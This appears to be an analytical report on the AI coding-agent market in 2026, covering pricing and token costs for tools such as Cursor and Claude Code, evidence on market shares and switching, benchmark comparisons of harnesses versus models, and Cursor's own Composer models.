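Private companies in the United States don't have to publish accounts, and Cursor, Cognition and Replit have mostly chosen when to announce their annualised revenue. Replit announced $150 million in September 2025, and Cursor announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion. Cognition said that Devin's annualised revenue had reached $73 million in June 2025, before it bought Windsurf, and that the company had used less than $20 million of cash since its founding. These figures are more than a year old. They show that the companies found customers quickly, but they can't be used to rank them in December 2026.

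Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said on stage in September 2026 that revenue was $600 million, up from about $200 million the summer before (Constantin, 2026, *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it*). He didn't say what period this covered, but at that rate of growth it is most likely an annualised figure. If revenue grew steadily between the two dates, Lovable's actual sales over the previous twelve months were about $400 million.

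None of these announcements included a gross margin. A 20 percent margin would leave Lovable $120 million a year for staff, marketing and other expenses, while a 60 percent margin would leave $360 million. Its free plan makes the difference between the two accounting methods especially large, since many people can use free credits without paying. A builder that reports a high margin should therefore say where it records the cost of free users.

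Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether these companies have any margin left after paying for tokens. Their pricing is a better guide, because companies rarely annoy customers with a new billing system unless the old one was costing them money.

### Why flat subscriptions failed

A flat monthly fee worked well for code completion because a person could read and accept only so many suggestions in a day, which kept down the cost of serving each user.

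Agents removed that limit, so the cost no longer depends on how many hours the developer works. A developer can now give an agent a task and go to lunch, and the agent might call the model a hundred times in the meantime.

The login page job in the first section took six calls and cost about 32 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. In a 100-call job with the same opening text and the same amount of new text and output at each step, the agent would process 317,000 tokens of new text, reload 16.5 million from the cache and write 100,000, for a total of $6.89. Without caching, the job would cost about $69.

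Suppose three customers each pay an independent toolmaker $20 a month and work 20 days. Each day, the light user does one short job, the medium user does three, and the heavy user does three short jobs and one long one. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, and the table assumes the same ratio for cached text.

| User | Tokens, Opus 5.5 | Left from $20 | Tokens, Sonnet 5.5 | Left from $20 |
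|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $6 | $14 | $3 | $17 |
| Middling | $19 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| Heavy | $157 | −$137 | $79 | −$59 |

These users are only illustrative, and the toolmaker may get a discount. But the heavy user isn't an extreme case, since $157 a month is less than the $260 that an average developer costs at Anthropic's enterprise customers.

A subscription business can cover its losses on heavy users if it has enough light ones. With Opus 5.5, each heavy user cancels out the profit from about ten light users. A toolmaker with 100 customers, 5 of them heavy users and the rest light, has a gross margin of 30 percent. With 9 heavy users it breaks even, and with 15 it loses 45 cents for every dollar of revenue. A toolmaker can therefore go from profit to loss without losing any customers if a small share of its light users become heavy ones.

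A flat fee also tends to attract heavy users, who gain the most from it and cost the most to serve. A light user who would spend $6 on tokens has a reason to pay by usage instead. Switching everyone to a cheaper model helps only if customers accept it. This is one reason toolmakers have started to train their own models.

### The change to usage pricing

The main coding tools all changed their prices or limits in the summer of 2025:

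- **GitHub Copilot** began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests" in June and charged 4 cents for each extra one.
- **Cursor** replaced its $20 plan's 500 fast requests a month with $20 worth of model use at API prices, also in June. Some customers ran out within days or received charges they didn't expect, and Cursor apologised in July and offered refunds.
- **Replit** had charged 25 cents for each checkpoint, or saved step, of its agent's work. That summer it began to charge according to how much work the agent did, so simple changes became cheaper and complicated ones more expensive.
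- **Claude Code** subscribers got weekly limits at the end of August, on top of the existing limits that reset every few hours. Anthropic said some users had kept it running around the clock.

Counting requests, as Copilot did, only partly solves the problem. One typed request can lead to six calls or a hundred, which in the account above is the difference between 32 cents and $6.89. Charging for tokens, or for something close to them, ties the price much more closely to the cost. Weekly limits keep the price flat and cap the loss on each subscriber, which suits a company that wants to keep selling a simple plan.

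The new prices protected toolmakers from the cost of heavy use but made customers' bills harder to predict. Once customers can see what tokens cost, they can also compare a toolmaker's price with the provider's and ask what the difference pays for.

### What the same use costs from Anthropic

Anthropic includes Claude Code in its Pro plan, at $20 a month, and its Max plans, at $100 and $200. A light user with $6 of token usage a month would pay less for the tokens alone than for Pro. A moderate user pays roughly what the tokens would have cost.

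The difference appears with the heavy user. Anthropic spends 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, so serving $157 worth of tokens costs it roughly $91 at most. The actual cost is probably lower, because the 58 cents includes a share of the cost of training. If the $100 plan's limits allow this much use, Anthropic can cover its computing costs on the customer. An independent toolmaker that charged $100 for the same use and paid list price for tokens would lose $57. It would need a 36 percent discount to break even. These rough figures illustrate the margin squeeze described in the previous section.

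The $91 estimate may be too low. The 58 cents is an average over all of Anthropic's models and customers, and Opus 5.5 may cost more than average to run. When capacity is short, a subscriber may use computing that Anthropic could have sold to someone else at full price, and then the true cost is closer to $157 than to $91. This may be why individual subscribers face limits that can change at short notice. 极客公园 argues that Anthropic gives businesses priority when capacity is short.

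Large companies often can't buy the cheaper flat-rate plans. Anthropic's standard Enterprise plan costs $20 per seat and charges for usage at API rates, so the heavy user would cost $177 a month. An independent tool could compete at those prices if its markup were small or its harness used fewer tokens. Subscriptions of every kind make up only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so price pressure from flat-rate plans probably matters most for tools aimed at individual developers and small teams. In large contracts, much depends on unpublished discounts.

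### Cursor's price rises in 2026

Many companies had annual contracts with Cursor, so the move to usage pricing affected them only when they renewed. In July 2026, shortly before SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, some of these companies told The Information what happened after they renewed. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report.

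An IT consulting firm paid about $200,000 for 800 Cursor licences in the year to May, or about $21 per licence per month. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million to renew them for the same amount of use. That came to about $156 per licence per month, close to the token bill of the heavy user in the table. After hard bargaining, the firm paid $250,000, or about $26 per licence per month.

The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced renewal prices about five times as high as the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew and that Claude Code offered him a better deal.

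If $156 was near Cursor's real cost, Cursor agreed to lose a lot of money to keep the consulting firm as a customer. If the cost was nearer $26, the first offer included a very large markup, which Cursor dropped when the firm threatened to leave. The final contract may also have allowed less use than the old one. In each case, Cursor had little power to raise its price.

The sample is small, and people who talk to a reporter during a negotiation may have their own motives. Customers who renewed without complaint wouldn't appear in such a report. The cases also don't show that Claude Code is cheap. The same consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. That is 40 times its new Cursor contract, and enough to cover about 3,000 developers at $13 a day each, working 250 days a year. The firm was evidently willing to spend far more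 on AI, but wanted the money to go to the model provider.

Some companies were avoiding both Cursor and Anthropic by using open-source harnesses, and Constantin reports savings of up to 97 percent. A better harness alone is unlikely to save that much, since most of the bill is for tokens. Most of the saving probably came from also using cheaper models, which would reduce revenue for both Anthropic and Cursor.

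## Usage records and surveys: market shares and how readily developers switch

The companies that faced Cursor's new prices could bargain because they could switch to other tools. How many customers can do the same depends on which tools developers use and how many of them use more than one. Several kinds of records cover this, but they differ on which product leads and by how much.

### Signed work on public GitHub

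The largest count comes from GitHub, where programmers save sets of changes as commits and propose adding them to a project through pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub that carried an AI agent's signature by 30 November 2026. Claude Code accounted for 83 percent of them. Amplifying describes its measurements as independent.

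When a developer asks Claude Code to commit changes, it adds a line crediting Claude to the commit's description by default, and Amplifying can search GitHub for these lines. Devin works through its own GitHub account, so Amplifying can count its output exactly. When a developer runs Codex in a terminal, it commits under the developer's name and leaves no public trace, so Amplifying counts only the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens.

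The total adds commits to pull requests, although one pull request can contain many commits. If each of Codex's 5.1 million pull requests held ten commits, counting those commits instead of the pull requests would cut Claude Code's share from 83 to 69 percent. Replit's agent makes a commit after every prompt, which raises its count relative to a tool that commits once per finished job.

Mixed units are not the main problem, because Claude Code's share is almost the same when only pull requests are counted. In the week of 23 November, Amplifying attributed 1.9 million pull requests to Claude Code, 286,000 to Codex and 107,000 to Cursor, which gives Claude Code 82 percent of the pull requests from the six main agents. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), large estimates of this kind can swing by 30 to 40 percent between runs, but cutting Claude Code's count by 40 percent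 would still leave it with 74 percent.

More importantly, Amplifying's count covers only public projects, and companies keep most of their code private. GitHub Copilot has 4.7 million paying users but only about 4.3 million signed commits, less than one per user. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, and Windsurf leaves no signature. Developers can also turn signatures off, or lose them when they combine several commits into one. Claude Code's 83 percent is therefore its share of public, signed work, a measure that favours tools that sign by default.

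The mix of work on public GitHub also seems to differ from that in the paying market. Claude Code's public pull requests fall by only 11 percent at weekends, so each weekend day has about 13 percent of the week's total. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday had 6.3 percent of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the public work probably comes from hobby projects or agents that run unattended.

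Some of the weekly figures look unreliable. Copilot's agent fell from 12,025 pull requests a week in Amplifying's November edition to 170 in the December one, and Google's Jules, another cloud agent, fell from 23,134 to 9. A change in how these agents mark their work seems a better explanation than a real decline, because two unrelated products are unlikely to have lost 99 percent of their use in the same month. Such a change made Codex briefly vanish from the index in November 2025. Amplifying nevertheless treats Copilot's decline as real, since it counts that agent exactly.

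### Card payments, downloads and user counts

Ramp provides corporate cards, so it can see which AI companies its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceX's AI division. Ramp also sells a router, which passes requests to different companies' models, and software for managing AI spending, so it gains when customers want a choice of models or worry about their AI bills.

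These figures count paying companies, whatever they buy. A firm whose marketing staff use ChatGPT counts the same as one with 500 engineers on Codex, though engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Because 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what the two model providers receive, the provider with more customers could still receive less money. In October, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI's stayed flat, yet spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5 percent.

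Card records miss employees who use free tools, as Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) points out. They probably also miss many companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google.

A tool's measured market share can depend heavily on which products the category includes. Ramp (2026) ranks Cursor first among "AI Coding Tools", with 95 percent of the organisations that buy anything in that category. The category presumably leaves out Claude Code and Codex, because Ramp files their vendors under another heading.

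Developers and their automated systems download Codex 10.9 million times a week from npm, a public library of software packages, compared with 8.2 million times for Claude Code. These counts exclude many Claude Code installations because Anthropic recommends a different installer. Data on token traffic through routers also excludes much of the use of both tools, since they normally call their makers' models directly.

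Vendors' own user counts depend on whom they count as a user. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts Copilot at 20 million users, more than four times its number of paying users.

### What developers report

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39 percent of professional developers surveyed used Claude Code at work, 21 percent Copilot, 16 percent Codex and 12 percent Cursor. About 9 percent used JetBrains' own tools. The company surveyed more than 15,000 developers worldwide between May and July 2026, with regional quotas and weights to correct for people who already know its products. JetBrains makes programming editors and sells AI coding tools, so it competes with most of the products it asked about.

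*Developer Survey 2026* (2026), a larger survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Asked about coding agents, 66 percent chose Claude Code and 59 percent chose Copilot, according to the site's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Stack Overflow licenses its data to AI developers, so it has an interest in the industry's growth but no obvious reason to favour one tool.

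Copilot's share is almost three times as high in the Stack Overflow survey as in the JetBrains one. Stack Overflow may have asked only people who use agents, but that would explain little of the gap, because 90 percent of JetBrains' respondents use agents at least weekly. The wording probably matters more, because JetBrains asks about regular use at work, while a looser question would also count occasional users. Stack Overflow also relies on volunteers and does not appear to adjust its results to match the wider population of developers.

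Comparisons between years need care too. Stack Overflow reworded its main question about AI use in 2026 and changed how it identifies professional developers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*.

| Source | What it counts | Claude Code or Anthropic | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | Signed public commits and pull requests | 83% | Cursor, 7% |
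| Amplifying | Weekly npm downloads | 8.2 million | Codex, 10.9 million |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers that pay the company | 44.8% | OpenAI, 40.6% |
| JetBrains | Professional developers who use the tool at work | 39% | Copilot, 21% |
| Stack Overflow | Respondents' coding agents | 66% | Copilot, 59% |

Claude Code is probably the most widely used coding agent, since it leads both surveys and the GitHub count. Its lead among working developers seems closer to two to one than to the twelve to one in the GitHub count. The positions of the other agents are much less certain. Copilot does well in records that include people at large companies but barely appears in those that cover only public code.

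### How many developers use several tools

The extent to which developers use several tools at once (multi-homing) depends on what counts as a tool. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer polled nearly 1,000 software engineers in January and February 2026 (COR Summit, 2026), and most used between two and four AI tools (The Pixel Pioneers, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, 2026). In Stack Overflow's survey, at least a quarter of respondents must use both Claude Code and Copilot, if the percentages for the two tools describe the same group.

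JetBrains' figures suggest less overlap in regular work. The shares it gives for individual products add up to about 110 percent, so the average developer regularly uses only slightly more than one of them. Claude Code is the most-used coding tool for 31 percent of developers, or about four in five of those who use it. Many developers therefore seem to have one main tool and keep another for occasional jobs.

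Among businesses, the overlap between suppliers has grown quickly. Early in 2026, 16 percent of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year before, according to Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*. By October the share was at least 28.6 percent. (Only 56.8 percent of firms paid any AI company, and the two providers' shares add up to 85.4 percent, so at least the difference must have paid both.)

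Kharazian gives two possible explanations for the overlap. Different teams may prefer different models, or companies may be trying a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap should shrink. So far it has grown, which fits the first explanation better. But Anthropic more than doubled its share of businesses over the same period, so many of those companies may still be deciding.

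In early 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers seem to have also paid OpenAI. Axios reports the reverse, that 79 percent of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic, but that can't be right because 36 percent of firms paid OpenAI and only about 20 percent paid Anthropic. So Anthropic grew mostly by becoming a second supplier to companies that kept paying OpenAI.

The overlap is more one-sided between Cursor and Anthropic. YipitData, which analyses purchase receipts from a panel of consumers, found that 37.4 percent of Cursor's paying users also paid Anthropic directly between September 2025 and February 2026, while only 5.1 percent of Anthropic's also paid Cursor. These figures imply that Anthropic had about seven times as many paying customers in the panel, though many of them may use Claude only as a chatbot. More than a third of Cursor's paying users could benefit from an Anthropic price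 cut without signing up for anything new, whereas most of Anthropic's would have to become Cursor customers to benefit from a price cut there.

### How quickly the rankings change

In an earlier study, JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. Claude Code and Cursor then each had 18 percent, and Codex had 3 percent. Within about half a year, Claude Code had doubled its share, Codex had roughly five times as many users, and Cursor had lost a third of its users. Copilot fell from 29 to 21 percent over a full year.

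JetBrains calculates each tool's share of all professional developers, so growth in the number of AI users can't explain Cursor's decline. Part of the decline came from China, where Cursor's share fell from 28 to 16 percent. Still, the two tools that gained most belong to model providers, while the two that lost most had built their businesses largely on other companies' models.

Anthropic also overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers. Its share of businesses rose from 7.94 percent in April 2025 to 34.44 percent a year later, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). By February 2026, about 70 percent of first-time buyers choosing between the two picked Anthropic. First-time buyers are not switching suppliers, so a supplier can lose the lead in a fast-growing market even if it keeps all its existing customers.

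There is less evidence on individual customers who leave. YipitData followed 324 people who cancelled Cursor. About 15 percent of them subscribed to Claude three months before cancelling, about 30 percent in the month they cancelled and 39 percent six months later. The share subscribing to other specialist coding tools fell from about 20 to 12 percent, and the share subscribing to ChatGPT stayed near 4 percent. YipitData cautions that this does not prove Claude replaced Cursor. Most of the group still had no Claude subscription six months after cancelling. Some may have moved to a tool their employer paid for, which personal receipts would not show.

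A second comparison by YipitData suggests that Cursor's own troubles don't fully explain the shift. Among 1,710 people who had subscribed to Cursor before June 2025, the share who also paid for one of Anthropic's Max plans rose from 1.4 percent in early 2025 to 19.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Among 3,752 Copilot subscribers, it rose from 0.4 to 8.0 percent. Many customers apparently add the model provider's product first and decide later whether to drop the old one, so a toolmaker's subscriber count can hold up for months after customers have moved most of their work elsewhere.

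Published retention figures don't establish how readily developers switch. Anthropic reports net revenue retention, which measures spending, so it could be high even if many small customers had left.

### Shared formats

A team that changes coding agents can leave its code where it is, but it might have to give the new agent everything it told the old one about the project and set up the connections to other software again.

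Shared formats make it easier to move project instructions and tool connections from one agent to another. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in the project folder that gives any compatible agent instructions, such as how to run the tests or which coding style to follow. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. A team that has used it to connect an agent to its bug tracker can reuse the connector with another agent, though it usually has to enter the settings and log in again.

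Another standard, the Agent Client Protocol, lets an editor work with agents from different companies. JetBrains builds Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode into its editors and uses this protocol to support dozens of others, including Cursor. Developers can therefore switch agents without learning a new editor. JetBrains has a commercial reason to make switching easy, because interchangeable agents make its editors more valuable.

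The same formats that help an independent toolmaker win customers from Claude Code also make it easier for those customers to leave. Switching still takes some effort, because developers learn how a particular agent tends to fail and write instructions to suit it. But this knowledge goes out of date when the model changes.

### What holds large customers

Large companies switch tools more slowly than startups. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey, 56 percent of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, while 75 percent of those at small startups used Claude Code. COR Summit (2026) attributes the difference to slow purchasing, existing GitHub contracts and IT departments that prefer Microsoft's products. Developers' liking for Copilot doesn't seem to be the reason, since only 9 percent of all respondents named it as their favourite tool, compared with 46 percent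 for Claude Code.

Before a company lets a new agent read its code, security staff usually have to review the agent, lawyers have to agree terms, and administrators have to set up accounts and permissions. For a tool with a few dozen users, this work may cost more than a year's subscription. Gartner expects companies to find it harder to monitor and control agents as they run more of them in parallel, which would make administrative features more important.

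These requirements protect established sellers from newcomers much more than from each other. Amplifying examined the enterprise features of 13 agents for its December edition. Of these, 11 had passed SOC 2, a standard security audit, and 11 supported central login and account management, but only 3 could run on servers or a private cloud network under the customer's control. A bank that insists on such control has few alternatives and may stay with its supplier for years, but most large companies can choose among several products that meet their rules.

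Once a company has approved two agents, it can move work between them without another review. Usage-based pricing makes this easier because the company can send fewer jobs to one supplier without cancelling anything. However, a minimum-spend commitment may delay the saving until renewal.

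## Controlled comparisons: how much the harness adds to the model

When customers can easily move work between coding agents, a toolmaker that buys its models will struggle to charge a markup unless its harness gets better results from them than a free one would. Researchers can compare harnesses by running one model on the same tasks in several of them and counting how many tasks it solves in each.

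### What a harness could add

A harness can be very simple. mini-SWE-agent, a free harness of about 100 lines of code, gives the model only one tool, the command line. The model has to write its own commands to find the right files, edit them and run the tests. The harness keeps adding to the conversation until the model's context window is full.

Commercial harnesses give the model more help. Claude Code has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, and it can ask for a plan before any code changes. It condenses the history when the conversation gets too long and prompts the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. These features could help a model find the right context, keep to a plan and recover from errors. They also use tokens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions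 with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. To solve an issue, the agent has to make changes that pass hidden tests. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so they also repeated runs without changing anything.

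Repeating a run typically changed the result on 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13 percent, while switching models changed 26 percent. No harness led consistently. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Two other experiments used different tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 longer tasks. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, which works with any provider's models. Arjmandi used 61 tasks from private company code and 19 recent contest puzzles, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

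| Source | Model | Tasks | Share solved in each harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | Claude Code 95.1%, OpenCode 93.4%, mini-SWE-agent 93.1% |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 642 | OpenCode 97.7%, mini-SWE-agent 97.5%, Pi 96.0% |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 642 | Pi 96.6%, OpenCode 96.4%, mini-SWE-agent 95.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 642 | OpenCode 91.6%, mini-SWE-agent 89.9%, Pi 84.1% |
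| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | deepagents 50.0%, Anthropic's harness 48.8% |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 80 | OpenAI's harness 55.6%, deepagents 54.4% |

Inkling's results in Pi show the only large gap in the table. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points with Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons. The lead disappears on the 45 hardest tasks, where Claude Code solved 36 or 37 in each of three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. Arjmandi's sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. For Opus 4.8, the 95 percent interval runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's harness.

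METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result by measuring time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. In random resamplings of the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop 50.7 percent of the time with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat a more elaborate METR harness 14.5 percent of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Both models are now old, but the newer results for Opus 5.5 are consistent with these findings.

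On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the choice of harness made a somewhat larger difference. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese lab's report on its own open-weight model, gives scores for eight set-ups, ranging from 84.1 percent in Codex to 90.6 percent in the simplest mode of DeepSeek's harness. The model scored 88.0 percent in Claude Code and 90.3 percent in mini-SWE-agent. One of the simplest harnesses also did best on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, where scores ranged from 65.5 percent in OpenCode to 74.2 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

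Years of work on a harness may add little to the share of tasks it solves. Liu and Han found that a year-old version of Claude Code came within one task of the current version when both ran Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use.

All of these tests ran without a human user. METR noticed GPT-5 in Codex offering to save its changes for a user who didn't exist. Claude Code and Codex are made for people who check the work as it goes, so clear explanations or an easy way to undo a change may be worth paying for even though they don't raise a benchmark score.

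### When the harness matters

A buyer can't assume that the best harness for one model will be the best for another. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks, because the model often hit the response-length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

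A harness can also help a great deal when the model has a small context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens at a time and gave it 169 tasks. The model solved 43 when the harness kept the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old results and intervened when work stalled. Many current models can take in a million tokens, so this gain probably matters most to companies that run small models on their own machines.

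Some studies report much larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which the scores of five harnesses using the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. But one harness in that study scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one, so much of the difference may reflect how well the researchers connected each harness.

Harnesses differ more in cost than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Opus 5.5 cost nearly the same in all three harnesses, at 42 cents per attempt in Claude Code and 39 cents in the other two.

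The harness that sends the fewest tokens per call can still be the most expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step added to the conversation the model had to reload.

An efficient harness protects a toolmaker's margin only until rivals copy it, and it isn't clear that independents' harnesses are more efficient now. Arjmandi estimates that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8. Some runs left no usage record, and allowing for them widens the range to 0.7 to 2.3 times.

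### Several models in one harness

The same experiments also allow a comparison of different models in the same harness. Each gap below is the best score minus the worst, in percentage points. The figures for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, come from Liu and Han's summary of it.

| Tasks | Gap between harnesses, same model | Gap between models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hardest | 4 to 14 | 51 to 60 |
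| Dan and colleagues, all 642 | 1 to 8 | 6 to 13 |
| Dan and colleagues, 51 hardest | 2 to 22 | 25 to 45 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 17 |

The model matters more than the harness in every row. Dan and colleagues calculate that the choice of model explains 2.7 percent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds, and the choice of harness explains 0.3 percent. The task explains 32 percent, and most of the rest is variation from one run to the next.

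These gaps depend on which models the researchers included. Liu and Han's range runs from a model small enough to run on a company's own server to Opus 5.5, and few buyers would choose between those two. The best models score much closer together. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9 percent, each in its maker's harness. On the 51 hardest tasks, they solved 98.0 and 90.2 percent. For routine work, the choice of leading model may matter no more than the choice of harness.

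Older models seem to have depended more on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o's score ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on which harness was used. If this trend continues, better models will gradually take over work that used to distinguish one coding tool from another.

### Do models work best in their maker's harness?

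IDC sees a performance advantage in developing the model and harness together, which is plausible because each harness has its own tools and its own format for calling them. A model trained with one set may make mistakes with another.

Small models that learn from recordings of a single harness can perform much worse in others. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model whose makers had trained it in the OpenHands harness. It solved 49.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified there, 46.0 percent in Claude Code and only 20.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Another model fell from 52.6 to 8.4 percent in OpenCode, which couldn't read most of its tool calls. Before this training, the underlying models' scores varied less between harnesses.

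Some of what a model learns in one harness carries over to another. *SKT* (2026) reports that a small model's score in one harness rose from 4.9 to 13.6 after training in that harness, and to 9.3 after training in a different one, which is about half the gain.

Large models from the main providers show little of this effect. Opus 5.5 has no clear lead in Claude Code, and Arjmandi found no advantage for either provider's own harness. DeepSeek's model did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in the best mode of DeepSeek's own harness. DeepSeek had trained it in several harnesses, including OpenCode, Pi and multiple versions of Claude Code. A provider that sells its model to other toolmakers has good reason to train it in many harnesses, because a model that worked well in only one would lose sales to makers of the others.

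An independent tool that runs Claude can therefore probably solve about the same share of tasks as Claude Code. Its bigger disadvantage is the price its maker pays for tokens, which some toolmakers have tried to reduce by training their own models.

### How an application company makes its own model

Training a foundation model from scratch costs far more than most toolmakers can afford, so they start from an open-weight one. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

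The attempts took place in the same harness that Cursor's customers use, on tasks meant to resemble their requests. Cursor rewarded correct code and penalised unnecessary length and bad habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor says it also uses customers' interactions with Composer as a reward signal and releases improved versions several times a day. A rival without many users would find this approach hard to copy.

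Composer 2.5, built on the same base model, followed in May 2026. Cursor used 85 percent of the computing budget for its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The model scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, close to Opus 4.7's 80.5 and GPT-5.5's 77.8, according to handyai's newsletter *Model Drop*. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it matched Opus 4.7 at about 69 percent but was well behind GPT-5.5's 82.7.

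Composer's main advantage was its price. Cursor publishes scores and costs from CursorBench, its own set of tasks taken from real sessions. These are the results from July 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | $3.59 |

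Cursor wrote this test and trained Composer in the harness that runs it, so the comparison probably favours Composer. Outsiders can't try the model in another harness, because Cursor sells it only inside its own products. But the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to deeplearning.ai's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

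Composer's list prices per million tokens were $0.50 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. At those prices, the six-call login page job would cost about 6 cents, compared with 32 cents for Opus 5.5. The 100-call job would cost $3.71 instead of $6.89, a much smaller percentage saving, because most of the bill is for reloading cached text, which is priced the same for both models. A cheap model therefore saves the smallest percentage on the long jobs that made flat subscriptions unprofitable, unless its owner can serve cached text for well under 20 cents per million tokens.

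Cognition has a similar line of models called SWE, which began at Windsurf.

### What Cursor contributed to Grok 4.5

Cursor's data and training experience then went into a much larger project, SpaceX's Grok 4.5 (July 2026). Cursor called Grok 4.5 the first model it had built for more than software engineering. The training used "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026).

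Elon Musk described Grok 4.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, and a SpaceX chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. SpaceX has not published results for a version trained without Cursor's data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the data helped. Still, even if a toolmaker's harness is easy to replace, the toolmaker can own records of how developers work with an agent, which a model provider may want.

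handyai (2026) wrote that Cursor's Composer line appeared to be dead, at least for the moment. In early November, the models menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but not Composer, although Cursor still had a page promoting Composer 2.5 after the name change to Grok Build.

### Can companies save 97 percent?

Constantin reported savings of up to 97 percent for companies using open-source harnesses. That figure is the best case, and it is hard to check because the article's summary doesn't identify the models or tasks behind it, or state whether the cheaper set-up did the work equally well.

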